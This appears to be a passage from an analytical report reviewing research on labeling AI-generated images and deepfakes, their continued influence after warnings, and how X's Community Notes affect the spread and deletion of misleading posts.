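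Other experiments have found little or no spillover. Altay and Gilardi found none from AI labels on headlines, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest this may be because text and images mislead people in different ways. A follow-up experiment in *It Works When It Works* showed people labeled AI images and then unlabeled ones. The total effect on whether they thought a person had made the unlabeled images was close to zero. The researchers attribute this to two effects that cancelled out. Labels on some AI images implied that the rest were authentic, but they also reminded people that AI images exist, which made them more suspicious of everything.

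That explanation is plausible. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Hoes and others in which three strategies against misinformation lowered belief in it but also made people more suspicious of accurate information. However, splitting a near-zero total effect into two opposing effects generally takes stronger assumptions than comparing randomly assigned groups, so the near-zero total is the firmer result.

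These studies may disagree less than they seem to, because an effect of 0.057 SD is very hard to detect. By the usual rule of thumb, an experiment in which each person judged one post would need about 5,000 people per group to have a good chance of finding it. Asking each person about many posts reduces that number, but a null result from one or two thousand participants still doesn't rule out an effect as small as the German one. On current evidence, AI labels probably do make unlabeled images seem slightly more authentic, but other influences in a feed could easily cancel the effect.

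### How much a platform has to label

Even a small spillover could outweigh a larger direct effect if it applies to many more posts. Suppose each label lowers belief in the false item that carries it by d, and its presence raises belief in each unlabeled false item by s. With coverage c, the average change in belief across all false items is

(1 − c) × s − c × d.

Labels lower belief in false content overall when coverage, c, is greater than the break-even level of s ÷ (s + d).

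| Experiment and outcome | Direct effect d | Spillover s | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, accuracy of headlines (0 to 1) | 0.0324 | 0.0112 | 26% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, willingness to share false headlines | 13.7 points | 6.4 points | 32% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, belief in the event, all unlabeled images (0 to 1) | 0.091 | 0.019 | 17% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, unlabeled AI images only (0 to 1) | 0.091 | 0.011 | 11% |

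Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold for their warnings at about one-third, which is closer to their sharing figures than to their accuracy figures. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on 33% of the deepfakes experts identified, which is above every figure in the table but barely above the one for sharing.

These percentages are imprecise because the estimates of s and d both have margins of error. Using the worst and best ends of each gives a break-even coverage anywhere from 8% to 58% for the headline accuracy study and from 3% to 43% for the German one. The calculation also assumes that all posts are seen equally widely. A label added after most people have seen a post covers few of its views, so a platform that eventually labels 30% of false items might have labeled them for only 10% of the people who saw them.

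The calculation also assumes that the spillover stays constant as coverage changes, which is unlikely. Both accuracy experiments labeled half of the fakes, so they measured the spillover only at that level of coverage. In the example with 60 real posts and 40 fakes, 50% coverage raises the chance that an unlabeled post is real by 15 percentage points, but 17% coverage raises it by only about four. If real viewers adjust in the same way, the spillover at low coverage is much smaller than the experiments suggest, and labeling even a few fakes does more good than harm. Pennycook and colleagues also concede that the effect may shrink if people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

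Conversely, viewers might assume that platforms label nearly everything. They would then trust unlabeled fakes more than the experiments imply, and break-even coverage would rise. There is a little evidence on what people believe about coverage. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed one group of participants a set of posts in which every AI image carried a correct label. Afterwards, 67.3% thought they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although there had been none. The researchers warn that the question may have suggested the answer. Still, people who suspect missing labels when there are none are unlikely to assume that platforms label nearly everything.

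Origin labels, unlike falsity labels, never apply to false posts with human-made pictures. If missing AI labels make those posts more believable too, the break-even calculation must include them. Suppose half of all false posts use AI images and the other half use old or miscaptioned photographs. To label 17% of all false posts, the platform must then label about 35% of those with AI images. If only a quarter use AI images, it must label about 70% of them.

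### True claims with AI images, false claims with real ones

The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which paired true and false claims with AI and human-made images, can show whether people carry the inference over to human-made images. A control group saw no labels. Another group saw "AI-generated" on every AI image and nowhere else. A further group saw deliberate labeling mistakes, with the label missing from some AI images and present on some human-made ones.

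The researchers had made competing predictions in advance. Labels might prompt people to think harder about whether claims are true, which should improve their judgments of all posts, or at least of the labeled ones. Alternatively, people might use the label as a shortcut, taking "AI-generated" to mean "false" and no label to mean "true". Their judgments would then improve for some combinations of label and accuracy but get worse for others.

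For the most part, participants took the shortcut. Compared with the control group, the groups that saw labels were:

- better at rejecting false claims with AI images, which people correctly judged false 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't;
- worse at accepting true claims with AI images;
- worse at rejecting false claims with human-made images;
- no different on true claims with human-made images.

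An origin label therefore helps for the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, but does harm for the AI picture of the real Learjet crash and the old photograph of the Burj Khalifa. The Burj Khalifa case is the most worrying because miscaptioned photographs are so common.

To measure the overall effect, the researchers used a statistic called sensitivity, written d′, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to say "true" or "false":

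d′ = z(share of true claims judged true) − z(share of false claims judged true),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of zero means that a person cannot tell true from false claims at all. It was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, that is a fall from about 59% of judgments correct to about 58%. The difference only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, so the safest reading is that AI labels did not improve people's ability to separate true claims from false ones and may have slightly reduced it.

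Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for why labels made false claims with real photographs more believable. People may have misunderstood the label as a mark for falsehood and concluded that unlabeled posts had passed a check, as with Pennycook's headlines. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older tricks such as miscaptioning. It would be useful to know which is right, because explaining the label better could correct a misunderstanding but probably wouldn't draw people's attention back to the older tricks.

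*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labels lowered belief in posts with AI images, even when the posts' claims were accurate. Altay and Gilardi similarly found that people doubt accurate headlines labeled as AI-generated. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people dislike AI content in general, or can't see why a genuine news story would need an AI picture.

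This harm may be smaller in practice. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found too few true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they took fake posts and rewrote the captions to make them accurate. An image made to deceive may arouse more suspicion than one a newsroom would choose as an illustration. They add that most news agencies don't yet illustrate articles with realistic AI images, so the problem currently affects few accurate news reports.

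That could change as AI images become ordinary. A label that lowers belief equally in true and false claims improves people's judgments only on the false ones. If doubting a true claim is as bad as believing a false one, such a label does more good than harm only when most of the posts that carry it are false. AI labels may not meet that condition on a platform where people mainly use AI images for jokes, advertisements and honest illustrations. Falsity labels meet it easily, as long as the fact-checkers are usually right.

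Labels on the wrong posts are a further problem. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups before their experiment, and one group worried that mistaken AI labels on historic photographs could lead people to doubt events such as the Holocaust. Many participants said they would lose confidence in the labels if they saw errors, and one said a single error would be enough. Still, 75.7% of the survey participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, which suggests that people expect more from AI labels than the labels deliver.

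Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. The new label avoids false accusations partly by being vaguer. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a paper on EU labeling rules, adds that errors may affect some languages and cultures more than others, and that a false label can lead a platform to demote or remove a genuine post. It argues that people need an explanation of the label and a real opportunity to challenge it.

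### Real footage dismissed as fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* describes such claims as a potential strategy of denial in politics. The paper also warns that people can strategically use tools for reporting suspected deepfakes, so a politician's supporters could report a genuine clip to try to get it labeled.

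Labels could either weaken or strengthen a false denial, as the odds formula shows. Suppose a politician falsely claims that a genuine recording is fake, and viewers are 70% sure that it is real. The platform's detector matches the best one that Yu and colleagues tested on images, which caught 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of genuine items. If the recording has no label, a viewer who knows these rates should become about 85% sure that it is real, because the detector would probably have caught a fake. If the detector wrongly flags it, the viewer should become about 6% sure. Only about 16 in 1,000 genuine recordings would be wrongly flagged, but each flag would give a false denial apparently independent support.

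Few viewers know a detector's error rates, and the experiments on spillover did not include a denial by the person shown, so the effect of labels on false denials can only be inferred. The evidence is mixed. The small rise in belief in real photographs in Germany suggests that AI labels on other images make a false denial slightly harder, while the general suspicion reported in *It Works When It Works* would make it slightly easier. A review of 67 papers by Pfänder and Altay, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that people are more inclined to doubt true news than to believe false news. If so, someone who falsely denies real content is encouraging a doubt that people already tend to have.

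Some platforms can confirm that a recording is genuine when someone denies it. YouTube shows the words "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when signed C2PA metadata supports it. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a similar "Human-made" label, because "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect in Pennycook's research. Such a label would give viewers a reason to reject a politician's denial even if the platform hasn't caught every fake.

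Marking genuine recordings would also make unmarked ones look less credible, as happened to accurate headlines that lacked a "TRUE" stamp. C2PA metadata disappears when someone takes a screenshot of an image or uploads it to a service that strips metadata. A witness who films a police beating on an old phone and sends the clip through a messaging app may have no mark, while a broadcaster filming an official press conference will have one.

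## Influence that remains after a warning

A label can fail because viewers don't notice it, as happened with the small banner in the American experiments, or because they don't believe it. It can also fail when viewers accept that the content is false, but the content still influences how they judge the person or event. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

If people don't notice a label, a platform can make it bigger. If they doubt the label, the platform can ask somebody they trust more to attach it. Neither change would be enough if false content still influences people who know it is false, and the case for keeping such content away from them would be stronger.

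Researchers usually study the effect with invented news reports. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes a well-known example by Johnson and Seifert. Participants read that negligent storage of volatile materials had caused a warehouse fire, and later read a retraction. They acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the negligent storage when they answered questions about the fire. To measure the effect, researchers need a group that never saw the false claim, a group that saw it uncorrected and a group that saw it with a correction. Then

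share of the effect that survives = (corrected − never saw it) ÷ (uncorrected − never saw it).

### Why false information persists

One explanation is that people store both the claim and its correction in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort.

Another explanation for this lingering influence is that a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding. People build a mental account of an event as they learn about it, and if a correction rules out the supposed cause of a fire, their account no longer explains why it happened. Many people prefer a complete but false account to a true but incomplete one. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, point to experiments in which a replacement explanation, such as arson, eliminated the false claim's influence, though in other experiments it only weakened it.

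Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested whether retracted claims keep their influence because of a problem with recall or because of how people build their account while reading. Their 435 participants read that a company had caused a waterworks to shut down by dumping toxic chemicals, and then read a retraction. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned who the source was just before reading the statement, and others only afterwards. Credibility affected how much people still believed the claim, but only if they knew about the source beforehand. If the problem were only recall at the end, learning about the source afterwards should have had an effect too. It seems that people build their account while reading and don't rebuild it when they learn more about the source. This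 is a reason to show a label before the content, although the experiment varied when people learned about the source, not when they read the retraction.

A third explanation is emotional. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, combined 24 experiments and found that deepfakes heighten emotions. Someone who has watched a deepfake of a politician saying something repellent may still feel disgusted after rejecting the video as fake. That feeling would affect attitudes to the politician more than beliefs about facts.

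### A faked confession

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three survey experiments with deepfakes they had made themselves, so that nobody could have seen them before. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video, made to look secretly filmed in a bar, of a fictional local official named John Carter admitting he had taken a bribe. In a control version, slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

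Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with an explanation that deepfakes show people doing or saying things they did not do or say. Together, these are close to a falsity label. Others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), where 0 meant "impossible to say". The sensible answer for someone who disregards the video is 0.

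The third experiment, in Britain, used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. The experiment had no control version.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Judged the person guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | Confession drowned out | −0.40 | 12% |
| 1 | Deepfake, specific warning | 0.87 | 53% |
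| 2 (275 people) | Confession drowned out | −0.29 | 10% |
| 2 | Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86% |
| 2 | Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62% |
| 2 | Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47% |
| 2 | Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 90% |
| 2 | Real video, specific warning | 1.29 | 66% |
| 3 (223 people) | Real video, no warning | 2.00 | 83% |
| 3 | Deepfake, specific warning | 1.04 | 56% |

In the second experiment, the deepfake raised guilt ratings by 2.43 points (from −0.29 to 2.14) without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so about 37% of the effect remained after the warning. But only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning, and given the margin of error on the 0.91 points, the remaining share could be anywhere from about 9% to 66%.

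Some of the video's remaining effect came from people who did not believe the warning. Of the 34 people who were warned, 28 said that the video was a deepfake. If the other six had reacted like unwarned viewers and the 28 had ignored the video completely, the average guilt rating would have been about 0.14. The actual average was 0.62, so disbelief could explain roughly half of the remaining effect. The rest looks like continued influence on people who believed the warning.

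In one analysis, Clark and Lewandowsky looked only at people who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake. This group's average guilt rating was 0.87 in the first experiment (52 people), 0.43 in the second (47 people, including some who had seen only the general warning) and 0.67 in the third (30 people). In each experiment, about half of the group still judged the person guilty because of what the video showed.

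That result is striking, but the measure of belief was lenient. The researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together, and someone who thinks a video is maybe a deepfake still has some reason to take the confession seriously. People who accept a warning may also differ from people who don't, so comparing them with the control group is no longer a randomized comparison.

The attention check may also have inflated the results. The first two experiments included people who saw the confession only if they could say where Carter had hidden the money, a detail from the last seconds of the video. Anyone who believed the warning and stopped listening would have failed. The check excluded 29 people from the first experiment and 49 from the second, possibly including some on whom the warning had worked best. These exclusions can't fully explain the results, because the third experiment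 excluded only 15 people and had a similar result.

A more basic objection is that Carter is fictional. Participants had to imagine that he was a real official and that the video of him was fake. Some may have lost track of this and judged him by what the video showed, as viewers judge a film character by his actions even though they know an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this confusion in participants' written explanations, but concede that they can't rule it out.

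The warnings also reduced belief in genuine evidence. The specific warning removed about 36% of the confession's effect when it was attached to the real video. The general warning lowered guilt ratings without making people more likely to think the video was fake, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings.

### A faked witness

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two later survey experiments with larger groups. Each recruited 1,250 British adults, about 250 per group. All participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run that had seriously injured a woman. It quoted a fictional local politician, Christian Whittaker, complaining about dangerous roads, but did not connect him to the crash. Most participants then saw a deepfake of a podcast in which a woman said she had recognised Whittaker at the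 wheel. Some of them first saw a warning, for at least five seconds, that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its claims were probably untrue.

In the first experiment, the warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt by about 0.76 SD (calculated from the published test results). However, people who saw the warning still thought him guiltier than people who saw no video.

The researchers also tested whether a less credible witness would make the warning work better. They gave the woman a British accent in one version and an Indian accent in the other, because earlier research had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. Participants instead thought the Indian-accented video more reliable and Whittaker guiltier. Spearing and colleagues suspect that British listeners are better at hearing the flaws in an artificial British voice. The warning worked about equally well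 with either accent.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered guilt ratings but made the warning less useful. By the same kind of calculation, the warning lowered guilt ratings by about 0.73 SD when she was introduced as a doctor and 0.27 SD when she was introduced as a fraudster, presumably because the attack on her character had already reduced belief in her testimony. Together, the attack and the warning cut the deepfake's effect by about half, but guilt ratings were still roughly one SD above those of people who saw no video.

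The ratings suggest that the attack influenced even people who had seen the warning. This is odd, because the woman's criminal record is irrelevant if she never said those words. Some participants seem to have kept treating her as a witness, though a poor one, even after learning that the video was probably fake. Spearing and colleagues point out that attacking the person shown would also be a bad policy outside the laboratory, because that person is often real and has done nothing wrong.

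Spearing and colleagues attribute the remaining influence to a gap in the story, since somebody drove the car and Whittaker is the only suspect. By contrast, participants in the study by Mickelberg and colleagues formed an impression of a man called John from 27 statements about his behavior, including, in one experiment, that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. When the researchers retracted the damaging statement, participants fully discounted it in two of the three experiments. The statements about John were mostly unrelated, so retracting one left no gap in a story.

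If this explanation is right, a good correction should include what really happened, or who made the fake and why. A fact-check or a detailed user-written note can include this, but an "AI-generated" label discredits the content without giving readers another explanation.

### Damage to a politician's reputation

Fictional officials are easy to accuse because nobody knows anything about them. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber, 2026, *Communication Research*) used real politicians. Petrova describes the design in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). In 2021, more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults answered surveys at the start, two days later and three days after that. Some Americans saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising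 with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Some Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of both politicians after watching. Opinions dropped most among the politicians' own supporters, while opponents' ratings were already too low to fall much further. Fact-checks that refuted the statements point by point immediately afterwards made people believe the videos even less, but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

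This fits the emotional explanation better than the gap explanation, because rejecting a fake speech doesn't leave a crime unexplained. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week. Damage that lasts a week could matter just before an election, but it is a weaker argument for removal than permanent damage would be.

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. In this experiment, 2,085 people saw fake material that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos damaged people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, but a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it.

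The two results may be compatible. Few people believed that Pelosi supported the rioters, so a fact-check had little false belief to correct, and only the bad impression remained. A corruption scandal is easier to believe, and if the damage comes mainly from believing the accusation, disproving it should undo most of the damage. Nobody has tested this by giving the same fact-check to plausible and implausible deepfakes of the same person.

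A deepfake can create false beliefs even when people rate it low in credibility. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 Austrians real or manipulated videos of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Participants rated the deepfake low in credibility, but it still gave them a false belief and a worse opinion of her. The posts carried no warning, so the experiment shows only that a video can influence people who doubt it.

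### Deepfakes compared with text

The evidence is mixed on whether video influences people more than other media do, a claim some people use to defend stricter treatment of deepfakes. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies, only six of which compared deepfakes with other forms of misinformation. Two of the six found deepfakes more credible and vivid than text, two found them no more credible, and two found them no more effective than text at creating false memories.

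Newer studies have not established that false video influences people more than false text. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), a first-year student quickly made political deepfakes with easily available tools. Among 443 participants, the videos planted false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, but they weren't consistently more effective than plain text. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared text, AI-made still images and miscaptioned real videos among 982 Americans. They found an advantage over text only for miscaptioned video about the war in Ukraine. Soto-Sanfiel and Fu (2026), in *Deepfaking the Past*, found that both memory and belief faded faster for deepfakes than for text.

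In Dan's study, by contrast, only the fake videos did substantial damage to the politician, but crude edits did as much as AI-made ones. That would support stricter rules for false video in general, not for AI video in particular.

Long before deepfakes existed, studies found that people kept relying on false text about warehouse fires after it had been corrected. If continued influence justifies removing false AI videos, it also justifies removing a great deal of false text, and few people who support removing the videos would accept that.

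### From continued influence to removal

Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that labeling deepfakes is insufficient and that platforms and lawmakers should consider removing or prohibiting them. Some people use such results to make the stronger argument that only preventing exposure works, because labels merely inform people and informed people still use the content.

Labels inform many people, but not everyone. In the three confession experiments, 60% to 82% of people who saw the deepfake with a specific warning accepted that it was fake. Many of them pointed to flaws in the video to explain their answer and did not mention the warning. A small notice in a feed will probably inform fewer people than these warnings, which participants saw before the video began.

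People who know the content is false sometimes still use it, but only in part. The effect persists most when the false claim is the only available answer to a question, as with the hit-and-run. Mickelberg's retractions and Dan's fact-checks sometimes eliminated it. In the study of homemade deepfakes, the researchers debriefed participants by telling them the truth, and a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. A debriefing is much more thorough than a label, and 300 people may be too few to detect a small remaining effect, but the result suggests that a full explanation can remove influence that a short warning can't.

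The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. A warning that removes 63% of an effect has worked, though not completely. Removing a post prevents all of its influence on people who have yet to see it on that platform, while a warning like the one in the second experiment prevents about 63%. Removal therefore prevents more if the timing is equal, but a platform may need longer to be sure enough to remove a post than to label it. Suppose it could label a deepfake when 80% of its views are still to come, or remove it when 40% are. The label would prevent about 50% of the total influence and the removal 40%. This calculation ignores copies on other platforms and what people lose when a platform removes something by mistake.

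The largest gap in this evidence is how influence changes over time. Clark and Lewandowsky asked their questions right after the video, as did Spearing and colleagues, and none of the 22 studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed included a longer follow-up. Influence may fade, as the damage to Pelosi and Buma did. It may also grow through a sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but forget their reason for rejecting it. In that case, a warning that works at first could lose much of its value within a month.

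The argument for removing some deepfakes doesn't depend on whether they still influence viewers after a warning. A fake sexual video humiliates the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a label would leave most of the harm in place.

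## User-written notes and sharing on live platforms

X publishes its data on every proposed Community Note, including the ratings, so researchers can see what users share after a correction appears under a post, rather than what they say they would share.

### How a note gets published

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and only contributors can see it until it passes. To decide which notes pass, X uses an algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging. A simple majority vote would let a large group on one political side publish the notes it liked and block the rest.

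The algorithm fits a statistical model to all the ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = average of all ratings + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The scoring model infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, these viewpoints closely match left–right politics. If only one side likes a note, the model attributes that approval to the note's slant. The note's score reflects the approval that slant can't explain, and the note appears publicly if its score is at least 0.4.

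For example, suppose the average of all ratings is 0.3, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Both sides give note A an average rating of 0.9. Its score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so X shows it. Note B gets 1.0 from 90 left-leaning raters and 0.2 from 10 right-leaning ones. Its average rating of 0.92 is higher than note A's, but the model gives it a slant of −0.4 and a score of only 0.3, so it stays hidden.

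The real algorithm also pulls a note's score towards zero when few people have rated it, so a good note with few ratings stays hidden as well.

A published note can serve as an origin label, a falsity label or both. Chrysidis and colleagues found that 61% of notes on AI-made images mention AI. The rest rely on other evidence, such as a satellite picture showing that the building in the image doesn't exist at that location.

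### Reposts and views after a note

The main study of how notes affect a post's spread is *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, which Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues published in PNAS in 2025. They followed 40,078 posts from 2023 for which contributors had proposed notes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them.

The researchers compared each noted post with a weighted average of similar posts whose notes never appeared, because posts with and without a visible note may differ in how far they would have spread anyway. If the two spread alike before the note appeared, any later difference in spread is the estimated effect of the note.

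After a note appeared, a post got 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than its comparison. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%. These percentages come from the original article, for which the journal published a correction in March 2026 (*Correction for Slaughter et al., Community notes reduce engagement*).

The gap between the two sets of figures comes from delay, since a note can't affect what happened before it appeared:

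reduction over the whole life = reduction after the note × share of activity still to come.

The notes reduced reposts by 46.1% after they appeared but by only 11.6% overall, so about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the typical note appeared. For views, the reductions were 13.5% and 5.5%, so roughly six in ten views came before the note. These shares are approximate, because dividing one average by another doesn't give an exact average share. If the notes had appeared when half of the reposts were still to come, the same effect would have reduced total reposts by 23%, about twice as much. Even deleting the posts when the notes actually appeared would have prevented only the remaining quarter of reposts.

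The effect was larger for posts with altered media. This fits the survey evidence that discrediting a picture has the most effect when the claim relies on it, though people may also understand "this video is fake" more quickly than a dispute over statistics.

Chrysidis and colleagues cite X's own test during the pilot, which found that users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. A 46.1% reduction in reposts is compatible with this, because reposts lead to more reposts. If each repost leads to 0.9 more on average, a single repost starts a chain of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 reposts in total. If a note makes people 30% less likely to repost, each repost leads to only 0.63 more, and the chain shrinks to 2.7. An experiment that shows the note to some users and hides it from others misses much of this effect, because the two groups follow each other and see each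 other's reposts.

Chrysidis and colleagues also cite a study by Chuai and others that found no significant drop in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced notes across the whole platform. The two findings can both be true. In the 2023 data, only 17% of the posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. If those posts got 11.6% fewer reposts and the others were unaffected, reposts fell by about 2% across all posts with a proposed note, assuming both groups were about equally popular. A platform-wide comparison could easily miss a change that small.

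The main weakness in the 46.1% estimate is the assumption that a noted post would otherwise have kept spreading like its comparison. Raters from opposing sides may agree most readily once a falsehood has become obvious, for example because news outlets have debunked it. Interest in the post may have been about to drop anyway, in which case the estimate of the note's effect would include part of that drop. Matching the posts' past can't rule this out.

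### Authors who delete their posts

A note can also lead an author to delete a post. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study of 264,600 posts on X that had at least one proposed note, from June to August 2024 and from January to February 2025. Authors whose posts carried a public note were 32% more likely to delete them than authors whose posts had notes visible only to contributors.

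The study used the cutoff of 0.4 as a natural experiment. A note appears if it scores 0.41 but not if it scores 0.39, although only a few ratings may separate the two. Posts whose notes score just above or just below the cutoff should therefore be alike on average, apart from the visible note, so a sudden jump in deletions at the cutoff is evidence that the note caused them. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, needs fewer assumptions than matching posts by their past spread, but it measures the effect only near the cutoff. A note that almost everyone finds helpful might have a different effect.

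The 32% figure is a relative increase. If 10 in 100 authors would have deleted their posts without a public note, about 13 would delete them with one, and the other 87 or so would still leave theirs up.

Huaxia Rui, one of the researchers, thinks authors delete posts mainly to protect their reputations. Consistent with this, users with a verified check mark deleted their noted posts particularly quickly. Authors also deleted sooner when notes appeared sooner. An anonymous account that posts AI videos for advertising income has less reputation to protect, so the average may overstate how strongly such accounts respond to notes.

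Deleting the original post stops it from spreading further, which a note alone doesn't do. However, the correction disappears with the post, so earlier viewers who return to it won't learn that it was false.

### AI-made posts on X

Two studies have used Community Notes to compare AI-made falsehoods with other falsehoods. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) examined 91,452 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 with notes that raters had found helpful. They used a language model to read the notes and classified about 5% of the posts as AI-made.

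This figure may be too low. Three research assistants checked 400 of the posts and, on average, judged 75% of those in the AI group and 22% of those in the other group to be AI-made. If those rates held for the whole dataset, about a quarter of the posts would be AI-made. But the assistants often disagreed, so their judgments aren't a firm standard either.

After allowing for media type and account size and age, Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that misleading AI-made posts got 34% more likes, 11% more reposts and 10% more views than other misleading posts. The AI-made posts were also more often about entertainment (30% against 17%), less often about health (2% against 9%), and somewhat more cheerful. People may like many of these posts because they are funny or striking, whether or not they believe them.

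According to the paper's summary, AI-made falsehoods tend to come from smaller accounts, but the paper reports a higher average follower count for the AI posts (about 951,000) than for the other posts (586,000). Both could be true if a few huge accounts raise the average, but a platform shouldn't rely on account size to find AI fakes.

Chrysidis and colleagues examined a larger and more recent collection, with notes written up to January 2026. It covers about 66,000 posts with images and 86,000 with videos. Someone had proposed a note on each post, whether or not the note appeared.

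| | AI-made images | Miscaptioned images | AI-made videos | Miscaptioned videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged posts | 16.3% | 60.2% | 12.8% | 75.6% |
| Share among viral posts, relative to share among all flagged posts | 1.56 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 0.97 |
| Posts on which raters reached a verdict on a note | 30.5% | 28.4% | 36.2% | 29.5% |
| Average number of notes before one reached a verdict | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.26 | 1.41 |

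"Viral" here means the top 1% of posts each month by reposts, likes and replies. A value of 1.56 means AI-made images were 56% more common among viral posts than among all flagged posts. As in the earlier study, the popularity of AI-made images came mainly from likes, while miscaptioned photographs and videos got relatively more reposts and replies.

Chrysidis and colleagues conclude that raters agree more quickly about AI-made content once someone has flagged it. They base this on the number of notes needed and don't report how many hours agreement took. The advantage is clear only for videos. Raters reached a verdict on AI-made images barely more often than on miscaptioned ones, and even for AI-made videos they reached no verdict in almost two-thirds of cases.

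Both studies can include only fakes that somebody noticed. AI images that fooled every contributor are missing from the data, so raters probably find it harder to agree about AI-made falsehoods in general than about those that contributors flag. Chrysidis and colleagues also had to leave out posts that had disappeared. If public notes prompt people to delete their posts, the missing posts would include some cases where the notes worked.

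The researchers suggest that raters agree about AI videos because the videos still contain visible mistakes and because contributors can cite AI tools as evidence. Both advantages may fade. Among notes on images that name a specific AI system, 47% name X's chatbot Grok, often with a link to one of its answers. In the researchers' test, Grok 4.1 Fast detected 61% of AI images from early 2023 but 46% of those from late 2025. The detection rate of Gemma 3, another general-purpose model, fell from 82% to 62%. Grok also wrongly flagged 21% of real photographs over the whole period.

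Miscaptioned photographs outnumber AI images among flagged posts by almost four to one, so only about 40% of the images that Grok classified as AI-made would actually be AI-made. A contributor can give a chatbot more context than the researchers did, and newer models make fewer mistakes, but a chatbot's answer about an image is still weak evidence for a note.

### Notes that appear late or never

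More than 90% of notes proposed on X go unpublished, according to Fortune's 2025 report on a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA), which covers notes up to March 2025. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, studied 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Its paper *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X had displayed 8.9% of the notes written by people. Almost 80% were still waiting for a verdict.

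Some notes were waiting for more ratings, and X had held back others because their support came mainly from one political side. As a result, contested subjects get the fewest notes. X displayed only 5.7% of human-written notes on politics.

In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) objects that the agreement rule lets partisans block accurate notes, even on viral falsehoods with thousands of ratings. This is a real drawback, but the rule also makes the published notes worth trusting. Drolsbach and Pröllochs cite research finding that published notes are accurate and that people trust them. If X loosened the rule, it could cover more false posts, but it would probably publish more bad notes too.

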